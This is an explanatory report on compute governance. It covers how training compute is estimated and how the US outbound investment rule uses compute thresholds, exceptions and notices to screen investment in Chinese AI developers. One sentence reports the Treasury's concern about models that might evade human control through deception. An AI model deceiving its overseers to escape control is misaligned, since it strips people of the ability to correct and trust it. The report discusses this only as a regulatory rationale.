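# Investment restrictions and transaction screening as tools for compute governance

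## How money, chips and training compute are connected

Compute governance is the attempt to steer or observe AI development through the computing power it requires. Most of it concerns which firms may buy advanced chips and which borders the chips may cross, but a smaller part deals with money. The United States bans some investments in Chinese technology firms and requires investors to report others. The US Treasury collects bank reports of payments that appear linked to smuggling, and American officials have proposed that cloud companies, which rent out computing power over the internet, verify their customers' identities.

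The case for regulating money rests on the fact that training a large AI model requires buying or renting chips. The payments pass through investors, banks and suppliers that a government can license, question or fine. However, there are several steps between funding and a trained model, and the connection weakens slightly at each one.

### Counting operations

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses "compute" to mean chips together with the software and infrastructure that run them, and notes that the word can also mean the hardware alone or a processor's speed. The broad sense, computing power used to train or run AI systems, is the useful one for policy. Specialised chips supply this power, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), which were originally developed for computer graphics. Analysts commonly use Nvidia's H100 as a yardstick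 and convert other chips into "H100 equivalents".

An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. Operations are counted in FLOP, short for floating-point operation, and computing speed is measured in operations per second, or FLOP/s. During training, software processes a very large set of examples and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes. Running the finished model is called inference. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the industry, was for xAI's model Grok 4 and took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Training compute for leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

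Someone who knows the hardware can count the operations from the machine's side:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the maker's figure for the most operations one chip can perform in a second. For the H100, it is about 989 trillion with 16-bit numbers and roughly twice that with less precise 8-bit numbers. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a real training run achieves. It stays well below 100 per cent because chips must wait for data to move through memory and for earlier calculations to finish. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, puts the usual range for language models at 20 to 60 per cent. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the institute's methods, gives 30 to 50 per cent.

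The European Commission (2025) calculates training compute from chip time in an example annexed to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which accompany the EU's AI Act. Training a language model took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, or about 1.3 billion chip-seconds. Multiplying that by the chip's peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and an assumed utilisation of one half gives about 6.5 × 10²³ operations.

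The other method needs no knowledge of the hardware, only of the model and its data:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of one. To process one token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

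In a mixture-of-experts model, only some of the parameters, the "experts" selected for a given token, take part in processing it. Erben and colleagues explain that the formula should count only these active parameters. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using the active parameters, the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Counting all the parameters would give eighteen times as many and wrongly place the model above the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵.

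When a developer discloses enough for both methods, the estimates are usually close. Erben and colleagues report that they differ by at most about a factor of two, even where analysts had to guess some inputs. They also compared the parameter formula with a more detailed calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained partly on very long texts that the formula handles poorly, and found a gap of about 6 per cent. The European Commission lets developers use any method if they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent.

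### From operations to dollars

The price of training depends on chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of how the Allen Institute for AI trained a 32-billion-parameter model, which it released openly. The main stage of training covered 5.5 trillion tokens and ran for 9.5 days on 512 H100s, then for 35 days on 1,024, a total of about 977,000 chip-hours. By the parameter formula, this stage took about 1.06 × 10²⁴ operations. The same chips running at peak speed could have performed around 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations in that time, so utilisation was about 30 per cent across the whole period, including crashes and restarts.

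The bill covers more than that stage. Training and evaluating the reasoning model took 56 days on a dedicated cluster of 1,024 chips. Ettinger and colleagues price this at $2 per chip-hour, or $2.75 million in total. The main stage accounts for about 71 per cent of the chip-hours. Later training stages and evaluations used much of the rest, and half the cluster did no work on the main run for the first 9.5 days. The total excludes any substantial research beyond applying a recipe the team already had.

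The number of operations a dollar buys also varies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) records that the hourly price of chips rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026, enough to cut what a dollar buys by nearly a quarter.

The gap between spending and training compute is even wider at large companies, because they buy compute for several purposes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between inference and research and development in 2025, and that most of the research share in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Legal definitions count only part of the research share as training compute. If a developer trains on private synthetic data, the European Commission counts the operations used to generate it, including discarded samples. It excludes model evaluations, as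 well as exploratory research that improves a model only through what people learn from it.

### Why regulators look to compute

Governments could in principle regulate any of the things an AI developer needs, which include data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that compute is the easiest to regulate. It is physical, and a large training run takes thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. Only one firm can hold a given chip, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost. Officials can also count chips and look up their speed. Very few firms make them. In 2024 Nvidia held over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPUs, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of the world's advanced AI chips, and TSMC depended on lithography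 machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produced. Erben and colleagues add that compute tracks cost, so a rule tied to compute falls mainly on the developers with the most resources. Sastry and colleagues also see limits to regulating compute, because some specialised models could be dangerous with little compute, and close monitoring can expose personal data and trade secrets.

### How a developer obtains compute

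Anyone who wants to use AI chips must either buy them or rent them from someone who has them. Buyers may install the chips in an existing building or build a new data centre for them. A developer without enough income to cover buying or renting must first raise the money.

| Route | What changes hands | Who sees the payment | Kind of law that applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | Hardware, for a purchase price | The seller or reseller and the banks on both sides; customs officers see the goods if they cross a border | Export controls; banks' duty to report suspicious payments |
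| Renting cloud capacity | The right to run computations on another firm's chips for a time; the chips stay where they are | The cloud provider and the bank or card company that processes its bills | Customer checks, where a government requires them; export controls on the provider's own chip purchases |
| Building a data centre | Land, buildings, power and cooling equipment, networking and chips | Contractors, equipment suppliers, the power company, lenders and banks | Export controls on the chips; investment rules if foreign capital or a joint venture pays for the project; planning and energy law |
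| Raising equity or debt | Cash, in return for shares or a promise to repay | Investors or lenders, with their lawyers and banks | Investment rules; securities and banking law |

As Epoch AI notes, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, among others. Google and Meta own enormous numbers of chips, but their AI laboratories get only part of the capacity. The rest runs other products or, in Google's case, serves cloud customers.

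One cluster of chips can appear in several sets of records under different companies' names. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre that its competitor xAI had been using, and part of a second site. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100 equivalents and that the deal costs up to $15 billion a year. The firms that supplied the chips did not deal with Anthropic, and a bank that handles Anthropic's payments sees rent rather than a hardware purchase. The link between Anthropic's investors and the chips is even less direct, because the company also spends money on wages and offices, and nothing in a share purchase ties the cash to a particular chip.

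### Three tools and three aims

Investment rules govern the supply of capital. Inbound rules let a government examine foreign money entering its firms, while outbound rules cover money that its citizens and companies send abroad. The US Treasury's outbound rule took effect on 2 January 2025. A rule of this kind regulates deals, such as share purchases or the founding of joint ventures. It can apply even when no chips move, but it does not cover a developer that takes no money from the country concerned.

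Export controls limit which goods, software and technology, including advanced AI chips, can leave a country, regardless of who finances the purchase.

Payment and customer screening enlists private firms that already stand between buyers and sellers. An American bank that has reason to distrust a payment files a confidential suspicious activity report with FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit. A cloud provider subject to know-your-customer rules must establish who a customer is and what they want the computing capacity for before selling them any.

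These tools differ in what they act on and in whether they restrict or observe transfers of money, chips or computing time. Restricting a transfer means stopping it, and observing one means learning that it has happened or is about to. A single tool can do both, as the American outbound rule does. If a US fund wants to buy shares in a Chinese AI developer, the deal may be prohibited, or it may be notifiable, which means the fund can go ahead but must report it to the Treasury. A suspicious activity report informs the government but does not by itself block anything. Customer checks start as observation and become restriction when the provider refuses the sale.

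Verifying that someone has kept to an AI rule or agreement often requires establishing what they use compute for. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) defines verification as the ability to detect violations, and assumes that the violator is trying to hide them. Its ten methods include monitoring large payments for AI hardware and analysing customs data, both of which concern the acquisition of chips. Establishing what the buyer then runs on them requires other evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore separates locating compute from checking that known compute is not carrying out a large training run.

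Under one proposal, inspectors would locate compute by counting chips and following them through the supply chain, which its proponents expect to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres. To check how the chips are used, inspectors would test a register that each data centre keeps of its chips' work, for instance by re-running part of the declared work on machines that both sides trust. The operator would then have to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. A cloud bill may also list chip-hours, but it need not record what the chips did.

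## The 2023 order and the 2024 rule: how the United States screens outbound investment

On 9 August 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14105, which directed the Treasury to ban some American investments in Chinese technology companies and to require reports of others. Biden declared a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate transactions in property in which foreigners have an interest. The order applies to three sectors: semiconductors and microelectronics, quantum information technologies, and AI. Its annex lists China, including Hong Kong and Macau, as the only "country of concern", and the president can change the list.

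### The argument from intangible benefits

The order's rationale is that American investors give Chinese companies more than money, which those companies may be able to raise elsewhere. The final regulation, the U.S. Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), lists the "intangible benefits" these investors bring: standing and prominence, help with management, access to networks of investors and skilled people, access to markets, and easier access to further finance. The Treasury adds that the Chinese government can direct companies to obtain particular technologies and compel them to share the results with its military and intelligence services, so help for a commercial start-up may strengthen those services.

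This argument explains much of the rule's design. A venture capitalist who buys a few per cent of a start-up may join its board, recruit engineers for it and improve its reputation, so the rule covers small stakes. Someone who buys a company's shares on a stock exchange usually does none of this, so the rule exempts most such purchases. Several commenters asked for a general exemption for small deals, such as stakes below 5 per cent, or below both 5 per cent and $10 million. The U.S. Treasury Department refused because early-stage companies may want an investor's endorsement and contacts as much as the capital.

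Other commenters disputed the premise, and one wrote that the restriction rested on unsupported misconceptions about the Chinese government and Chinese businesses. The U.S. Treasury Department replied by citing the president's finding that countries of concern exploit or can exploit American investments. The reply does not include an estimate of how much American investors have sped up the development of any technology.

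A commenter also objected that a rule aimed at expertise and professional networks restricts the exchange of information, which the emergency statute does not allow a president to do. The U.S. Treasury Department answered that the rule regulates only transactions, and that giving a company access to expertise or contacts is not a covered transaction. This may settle the legal point, but it leaves a gap because the rule uses investment as a proxy for help. An American who advises a Beijing start-up and introduces it to engineers, without taking a stake, provides the benefits that worried the president but does not break this rule.

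### Three drafts

On the day of the order, the U.S. Treasury Department published an advance notice, *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2023), to set out the definitions it was considering and invite comments. It received sixty letters, many from business associations. At this stage the Treasury was considering four kinds of transaction: buying equity, making loans that can be converted into equity, setting up a new business, and forming a joint venture.

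The U.S. Treasury Department issued the full proposed rule, *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), on 21 June 2024. It extended coverage to investments that move an existing Chinese business into a sensitive activity, and it proposed alternative compute thresholds for AI models. The Treasury received more than 40 comment letters and issued the final rule in October 2024. The rule took effect on 2 January 2025 as Part 850 of Title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

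The exemption for limited partners, who put money into an investment fund and leave the decisions to its managers, changed with each draft. The 2023 notice suggested exempting passive stakes below a size to be decided. The June 2024 proposal offered two versions, one exempting passive stakes of up to half the fund's assets and the other exempting stakes of up to $1 million. Commenters who stated a preference chose the half-of-assets version, and one reported that 255 of a random sample of 400 such investments exceeded $1 million. The U.S. Treasury Department nevertheless rejected that version, reasoning that a large American institution can lend a Chinese company legitimacy through a fund even if the institution stays passive. The final rule exempts stakes of up to $2 million, as well as larger ones if the fund agrees by contract not to use the American partner's money for deals the rule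 covers.

### Taking a deal through the rule

Suppose a venture capital fund in California wants to buy 4 per cent of an unlisted Shanghai start-up that develops AI systems. No official examines the deal in advance, so the fund must work out for itself whether the rule prohibits the purchase, requires notification or does not apply.

The California fund first checks whether it is a US person. The term covers any American citizen or permanent resident, wherever they live; any entity organised under American law, including its foreign branches; and anyone who is in the United States. The fund plainly qualifies. So does the American subsidiary of a foreign company, although the foreign parent does not. One commenter worried that the definition would cover foreigners who happened to approve a deal while passing through the country. The U.S. Treasury Department thought this would be rare and that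 travellers could plan around it.

Next comes the kind of deal. The final rule has six kinds of covered transaction:

- buying shares, or an interest that can become shares, such as convertible debt;
- lending on terms that give the lender a share of profits, the right to appoint directors, or similar rights that ordinary loans lack;
- converting an interest acquired since 2 January 2025 into shares;
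- acquiring, leasing or developing land, property or other assets in China in order to create a business in a listed technology activity, or to move an existing Chinese business into one;
- entering a joint venture, anywhere in the world, with a Chinese person or company, if the venture will engage in a listed activity or plans to;
- investing as a limited partner in a non-American fund that the investor knows is likely to put money into Chinese companies in the three sectors, if the fund then makes a deal that the rule would catch.

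Conversion counts as a separate transaction because a company's business can change after the original deal. An investor may lend to a start-up that later moves into a prohibited activity, and then be unable to take the shares. Commenters warned that this risk would deter investors. The U.S. Treasury Department suggested that investors use the original contract to obtain promises about the company's future activities.

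#### Who counts as a covered foreign person

The fund must then check whether the company is a covered foreign person, which in most cases means a "person of a country of concern" that engages in a listed activity. Persons of a country of concern include the Chinese government, Chinese citizens and permanent residents who are neither citizens nor permanent residents of the United States, and any entity that is organised, headquartered or mainly doing business in China. An entity elsewhere also qualifies if such persons together hold at least 50 per cent of its equity, its voting interest or the voting power of its board.

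The 50 per cent test applies at every level of ownership. If Chinese citizens own half of a Singapore holding company, that company counts as a person of a country of concern. If the holding company owns half of a Malaysian firm, the Malaysian firm counts too, even though the citizens' indirect share is only a quarter. A start-up in California can also count if its Chinese founder owns half of it and is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident of the United States. Commenters asked the U.S. Treasury Department not to add up the holdings of unrelated shareholders, because tracing them all is difficult. The Treasury kept the test, which it regards as a bright line that investors can apply.

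To meet the other half of the definition, a company must engage in a listed activity, such as designing, making or packaging chips, developing quantum computers, or developing AI systems that are for certain military, surveillance or security uses or are trained with compute above a threshold. Any amount of the activity is enough. Commenters wanted an exemption for companies that do a little of it alongside unrelated business, but the U.S. Treasury Department saw no way to confine an investor's help to the unrelated business. A company that stops the activity while it raises money and resumes it afterwards still meets this half of the definition. The company must perform the activity itself, so one that only supplies goods or services to an AI developer does not become a covered foreign person by doing so.

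A separate test covers holding companies, through which investors often buy. A company with no Chinese nationality and no listed activity of its own still counts if it has a stake in, a board seat on or contractual power over Chinese companies that do engage in such activities, and those companies account for more than 50 per cent of its revenue, net income, capital expenditure or operating expenses. The investor ignores any company that contributes less than $50,000 to the measure being used, and cannot combine different measures, so 20 per cent of revenue and 31 per cent of capital expenditure would not meet the threshold. One commenter wanted to drop the two spending measures because revenue and income are easier to find out. The U.S. Treasury Department kept them because a young company that spends heavily on equipment may have no revenue.

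Finally, a Chinese company that forms a joint venture with an American partner becomes a covered foreign person if the venture engages in a listed activity, even if the company itself does not.

#### What the investor must know

The rule normally covers a deal only if the US person knows the facts that make the rule apply. Knowledge includes awareness that a fact is highly probable, as well as anything the investor would have learned through a "reasonable and diligent inquiry". For the California fund, this inquiry means questioning the start-up, seeking contractual assurances, and checking the answers against public sources and commercial databases. Officials consider all the circumstances when judging the inquiry. If the fund inquires properly and still has no reason to know about a listed activity, the rule doesn't cover the purchase.

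Commenters pointed out that only the target company has much of the information, that public records are extensive and often not in English, and that venture deals move quickly. Some asked for a guarantee that investors who took specified steps would not face enforcement. The U.S. Treasury Department acknowledged the difficulty but gave no such guarantee. It also would not limit the test to information the investor already had, since that might reward deliberate ignorance. In practice, the result depends heavily on the start-up's own answers. This is a particular weakness for AI, because an outsider may have no independent way to check how a developer trained its model.

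#### Exceptions

Even a deal with all these features may be an excepted transaction. Besides the limited-partner exemption, the rule excepts:

- publicly traded securities, on American or foreign exchanges, and shares in registered funds such as index funds;
- derivatives that carry no right to acquire shares or assets in a covered foreign person;
- purchases that buy out the whole Chinese interest in a company, so that it is no longer a covered foreign person;
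- transfers from an American parent to a subsidiary that it controls, to support existing operations or new activities outside the listed ones;
- shares and options that employees receive as pay.

The rule also exempts binding capital commitments made before it took effect on 2 January 2025 and some passive members of lending syndicates that acquire shares when a borrower defaults. The exception for listed shares does not cover an investor who also obtains rights beyond ordinary minority protections, such as a board seat. Nor does it cover an underwriter who buys shares before a company goes public in order to resell them, because the shares are not yet publicly traded and the underwriter is helping the company reach the market.

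None of the exceptions covers the California fund's purchase, because the fund is buying unlisted shares directly. Whether the purchase is prohibited or only notifiable depends on what the start-up does. For example, the purchase is prohibited if the start-up is developing an AI system designed exclusively for military use, but the fund only has to notify the Treasury if the system is also designed for other uses. The Treasury can exempt a deal in the national interest, but expects to do so only in exceptional circumstances.

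A deal that would otherwise need only a notice is prohibited if the start-up is on one of several American government lists, such as the Commerce Department's Entity List of foreign parties subject to export restrictions. The rule prohibits investment in a listed company only if the company also engages in one of the activities the rule covers.

### Notices after the event

An investor who makes a notifiable deal must report it within 30 calendar days after completion. The notice identifies the parties and their ultimate owners, describes the target's listed activity and gives the commercial reason for the deal. The investor must keep the supporting records for ten years, and officials can ask for more documents. When one commenter asked for 90 or 180 days to report, the U.S. Treasury Department replied that investors should be gathering the information well before completion.

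Investors file the notice after the money has moved, so it cannot serve as a request for permission. It is meant to show officials which sectors are attracting American capital and to inform later policy. Every new funding round needs its own notice, even if the company has not changed.

An investor who learns after completion that a deal would have fallen under the rule has 30 days to report it, whether the deal would have been prohibited or notifiable. The investor must explain what inquiries it made and why those inquiries did not uncover the fact. But it has no duty to keep monitoring the company. If the Shanghai start-up develops only harmless software when the fund invests and turns to military AI two years later, the fund need not report the change. A commenter proposed closing this gap, but the U.S. Treasury Department declined, saying it had weighed the value of the information against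 the burden on investors. The notices therefore record a company's activities at the time of investment and may not show how it later uses its computing power.

### Foreign subsidiaries and American executives abroad

Part 850 also places duties on the US parent of a "controlled foreign entity", which makes the rule harder to avoid by investing through a foreign entity. A US person is a parent if it holds more than 50 per cent of a foreign entity's voting interest or of the voting power of its board, is its general partner or managing member, or acts as investment adviser to a foreign fund. The parent must take "all reasonable steps" to stop the entity from making any deal that would be prohibited for a US person, and must report any deal that would be notifiable. These steps can include contracts, staff training, internal controls and audits.

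Indirect ownership is calculated differently here than in the test for Chinese ownership. A controlled subsidiary's whole holding counts as its parent's, but a holding through a minority stake counts only in proportion to that stake. If an American company owns 60 per cent of a Dutch firm that holds 60 per cent of the votes in a Korean one, the American company is treated as holding all 60 per cent of the Korean votes. If it owned only 40 per cent of the Dutch firm, its share would be 24 per cent.

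Americans who work for foreign investors also may not "knowingly direct" a deal that would be prohibited for an American. This applies to officers, directors and others with executive responsibilities, and only if they use their authority to order or approve the deal. The June 2024 draft also named senior advisers, but the U.S. Treasury Department removed them after commenters objected that advisers do not usually make decisions. An American partner at a London fund can stay within the rule by withdrawing from all three of the fund's decision, work on the documents and negotiations with the target. The fund can still make the investment, and any penalty for a violation falls on the American.

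### Why there is no licence and no list of targets

The United States has long reviewed inbound investment through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which examines foreign purchases of American businesses case by case. For every deal that parties file, CFIUS assesses whether the foreign buyer would gain control, a judgement that depends heavily on the facts of the deal. The outbound rule uses numerical tests instead, because the U.S. Treasury Department wanted investors to be able to apply them without a ruling. Treasury had already ruled out both case-by-case review and prior authorisation in its 2024 proposal.

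Several commenters nevertheless asked for licences. One suggested approving investments in AI companies that could show they did not pass their systems to military or intelligence users. The U.S. Treasury Department thought that reviewing deals individually would take a lot of time and staff. It also doubted that applicants would get the approvals they wanted, since a system powerful enough to fall under the prohibition could have military uses whatever its developer intended.

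Others asked for a list of covered foreign persons. Investors already screen counterparties automatically against sanctions lists, and one commenter noted that without a list they would need a separate manual process. The U.S. Treasury Department gave several reasons for refusing. A list would go out of date quickly and miss young companies that officials had not heard of. Investors might assume that any company missing from it was safe, and companies on it could reorganise to escape. A list could also mislead investors, because an American may be free to buy a few publicly traded shares in a company but not a controlling stake in it.

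The point about young companies is the most persuasive, since an investor negotiating with a start-up usually knows more about it than the government does. It is less convincing for large, established developers, which officials could easily identify. The Treasury also relies on other agencies' lists when it turns notifiable deals into prohibited ones. A partial list alongside the duty to inquire would have reduced the work of checking well-known companies, at the risk of the false reassurance officials worried about. Self-assessment also has a drawback for the government, because an investor who wrongly decides that a deal is outside the rule won't file anything that would alert officials to the mistake.

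### Which routes to compute the rule reaches

Part 850 treats the various ways of obtaining and paying for computing power very differently.

| Route | Position under Part 850 | Other American law |
|---|---|---|
| Buying unlisted shares in a Chinese AI developer | Prohibited or notifiable if the developer engages in a listed activity | Sanctions, if the developer is subject to them |
| Making an ordinary loan to the developer | Outside | Sanctions; banks' duty to report suspicious payments |
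| Buying the developer's listed shares | Excepted, unless the buyer gains special rights | Sanctions on the securities of named companies |
| Selling chips to the developer | Outside | Export controls |
| Renting cloud capacity to the developer | Outside | Export controls on the provider's own chip purchases; customer checks where required |
| Building an American-owned data centre in China | Prohibited or notifiable only if the new business will engage in a listed activity | Export controls on the chips |

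The rule has the most force over unlisted equity. It applies whatever the developer does with the money, so an investor cannot avoid it by earmarking the funds for wages or for a harmless product. But Part 850 would not apply if an American bank lent the same developer the same sum to buy chips. The 2023 notice listed bank lending and payment processing among the activities that the U.S. Treasury Department did not mean to restrict. Excluding bank lending follows from the argument about intangible benefits, since an ordinary lender has little reason to help run the borrower's business. However, it leaves a large gap in the rule as a way of limiting compute, because the developer can buy just as many chips with a loan.

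The loan can even be secured on the developer's shares. If the developer defaults and the bank takes the shares, the bank acquires equity and the rule applies, unless the developer pledged the shares before 2 January 2025. To protect lenders, the U.S. Treasury Department added that taking the shares is not a covered transaction if the bank did not know, when it made or bought the loan, that they were shares in a covered foreign person.

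The exception for listed shares also leaves a large amount of capital unrestricted. One commenter called the treatment of index funds a loophole. The U.S. Treasury Department answered that it had deliberately excluded investments unlikely to carry intangible benefits. That reasoning is consistent, but companies that can afford many thousands of chips are often listed, and American shareholders can still support their share price.

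Sales of chips and computing time fall outside Part 850 because neither gives the seller a stake in the buyer. The U.S. Treasury Department notes that selling goods or services does not ordinarily create a joint venture. An American cloud company can therefore rent computing capacity to a Chinese developer without triggering the rule, even if the developer uses it to train a model that would make an equity investment in the developer illegal. The rule would apply if the cloud company took shares in the developer instead of rent.

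#### Data centres and supercomputers

Whether the rule covers an American firm's planned data centre in China depends on what the new business will do. A subsidiary organised under Chinese law is a person of a country of concern even if Americans own all of it. If the subsidiary will design chips or develop AI systems of a listed kind, buying land for that purpose is a covered transaction, even if the firm never builds anything. Officials can look for evidence of that purpose in business plans, letters to the Chinese government and presentations to investors. The exception for transfers within a corporate group does not extend to new listed activities. But housing servers and renting them out is not itself a listed activity, and what customers do with the servers does not count as the subsidiary's own activity.

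As an exception, the rule prohibits investment in a Chinese business that develops, installs, sells or produces a supercomputer that uses advanced chips and exceeds a set capacity. In its 2023 notice, the U.S. Treasury Department put the limit at 100 petaflops for 64-bit numbers or 200 petaflops for 32-bit numbers, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet or less (about 1,180 cubic metres, roughly a hall 20 metres square and 3 metres high). A petaflop here means 10¹⁵ operations a second.

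These figures limit a machine's speed but not how long it runs. At the 32-bit limit, a supercomputer working at full speed for 30 days would perform about 5 × 10²³ operations. It could do more with the less precise numbers common in AI training. Because the clause refers to space, it is partly a test of density, so the same chips spread through a much larger building might not meet it. The 2023 wording mentioned only installation or sale to third-party customers. By 2024 the U.S. Treasury Department had added development and production and dropped the reference to customers, which made it clearer that a company installing a machine for its own use would also be covered.

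The provision on land and buildings applies only to assets in a country of concern, so an American company could build a data centre in Malaysia and rent all of it to a Chinese developer without making a covered transaction, although export controls might still govern the chips inside. A joint venture with the developer could be covered, because the rule covers joint ventures anywhere in the world if the venture itself will engage in a listed activity.

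One commenter proposed that the rule also prohibit investment in the computing clusters needed to train the most advanced AI systems. The suggested test combined theoretical computing capacity with network connections faster than 100 gigabits a second, since training across many chips depends on moving data quickly between them. The U.S. Treasury Department left such a clause out of the final rule because it wanted more time to work out how to avoid covering clusters that serve ordinary consumer and commercial purposes. It said it would consider a similar clause in a later update.

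## Training compute as a legal threshold in the 2024 rule

Part 850 restricts American investment in AI developers based partly on how many operations are used to train their models. An American who invests in a Chinese company developing an AI system trained with more than 10²³ operations must notify the Treasury. The rule bans the investment if training uses more than 10²⁵ operations, or more than 10²⁴ for systems trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA sequences.

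The U.S. Treasury Department counts "computational operations", whether integer or floating-point, without adjusting for precision, so an operation on 8-bit numbers counts as much as one on 64-bit numbers. Part 850 defines "AI system" and "develop", but it does not define training compute or prescribe a way to estimate it.

### The end-use tests

A system can also fall into either tier because of its purpose, however little compute its training took. The ban covers any system that the company intends for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, and any system designed exclusively for such use. The notice requirement covers systems designed partly for those uses, and systems that the company intends for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a computer system) or the control of robots. Meeting any one test is enough, so an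 investor in a start-up whose small model controls a surgical robot must file a notice. Commenters asked for exemptions for medical and automotive robots, but the U.S. Treasury Department refused because the same control technology has military uses.

Commenters also complained that investors would struggle to tell a system designed for military use from one designed exclusively for it. The US-China Business Council (2024), which represents American companies that trade with China, asked for examples of banned deals and for technical criteria based on facts. The U.S. Treasury Department kept the ordinary meaning of "design" and suggested that investors might consider who funds the developer, who its customers are, how far it has customised the model, what data it used and how the model performs in tests. It added that the compute thresholds would sometimes make this inquiry unnecessary. For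 example, an investor doesn't need to know the purpose of a model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

A few commenters wanted the notice requirement to depend on compute alone. The Treasury kept tests for both compute and intended use, because a small model built for surveillance and a large general-purpose model could each matter to national security.

### How the Treasury chose the numbers

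The 2023 notice described the AI investments of concern by end use. Some commenters suggested also covering the most advanced general models, identified by technical measures. In June 2024, the U.S. Treasury Department proposed several possible thresholds.

| Threshold | Options in June 2024 | Final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 10²³, 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ | 10²³ |
| Ban, AI systems in general | 10²⁴, 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ |
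| Ban, mainly biological sequence data | 10²³ or 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |

The U.S. Treasury Department argued that powerful general models could help someone design chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or speed up military decisions. It also mentioned models that might evade human control through deception. It was concerned that models trained on biological data could be used to design biological weapons.

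Several commenters asked for a ban threshold of 10²⁶, the least restrictive option. They thought it would better identify the systems that pose acute threats, and it matched President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to report models above that level to the government. One pointed out that developers had already used 10²⁵ operations to train some widely available commercial models. No commenter chose among the three options for notices, but some wanted the Treasury to explain clearly whichever number it picked.

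Commenters disagreed more about the biological threshold. One supported 10²⁴, another preferred separate rules on the use of biological data, and a third wanted only a notice requirement, arguing that the evidence linking training compute to biological risk was inconclusive and that much work in the life sciences is open. The U.S. Treasury Department kept the ban. Its threshold for biological models was ten times higher than the 10²³ reporting threshold in the 2023 order, although its threshold for general models was ten times lower than the order's. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than three weeks after Part 850 took effect, but the thresholds in Part 850 remained.

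The U.S. Treasury Department explained its choices by citing the comments, advice from government specialists, the order's thresholds and forecasts of growth in computing power. It also considered how many existing models were above each level and where they came from. It chose 10²³ for notices based on how many publicly known Chinese models the threshold would cover, and described these models as the lower end of large-scale AI. It said the ban thresholds would also cover a number of unnamed Chinese models whose scale and capability had implications for national security.

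This is a sensible way to control how many companies a rule affects, but it doesn't show that models become dangerous at 10²⁵ operations. The Treasury did not identify any ability that models have at that level but lack at, say, 5 × 10²⁴. The numbers are also round powers of ten fitted to the Chinese industry of 2024, so it is important to keep them up to date.

#### The duty to reassess

Notes in the regulation require the Treasury Secretary to assess periodically, with the Commerce Secretary, whether the thresholds still address the threat, and to update them by public notice. The notes set no timetable. Treasury expected the thresholds to need changes and said it did not expect to apply new ones to past investments.

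The US-China Business Council wanted reassessment to keep the rule confined to the most advanced applications, which would normally mean raising the thresholds. If training compute for leading models continues to grow fivefold a year, it will increase tenfold in about 17 months, and what was a frontier level of compute will soon be ordinary. But developers also learn to get the same performance from fewer operations, which is a reason to lower the thresholds. The duty to reassess includes no guidance on which consideration should prevail.

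#### The postponed threshold for clusters

One commenter proposed a threshold for computing clusters, which would have applied to hardware instead of a trained model. The U.S. Treasury Department put off the proposal and noted that it resembled a reporting requirement in the 2023 order. That requirement covered clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s working with 16-bit numbers. At 40 per cent utilisation, such a cluster would perform 10²⁵ operations in under three days.

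A cluster threshold would have a practical advantage because an investor can count a company's chips before the company trains anything. Its weakness is that the same chips can run a shopping assistant or a weather forecast.

### What the thresholds cost to cross

An investor or official can convert a threshold into chip time by dividing it by the useful work one chip does in an hour:

chip-hours = operations ÷ (useful operations per second × 3,600)

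A reasonable figure for an H100 is 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its 16-bit peak. At that speed, 10²³ operations take about 69,000 chip-hours and 10²⁵ take about 6.9 million.

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual H100 rentals from specialist AI cloud companies stood at $2.74 per chip-hour, while the median advertised rate across 34 providers was $3.53.

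| Training compute | Chip-hours | Time on 1,024 chips | Cost at $2.74 | Cost at $3.53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 69,000 | 3 days | $190,000 | $245,000 |
| 10²⁴ | 694,000 | 28 days | $1.9 million | $2.5 million |
| 10²⁵ | 6.9 million | 283 days | $19 million | $25 million |

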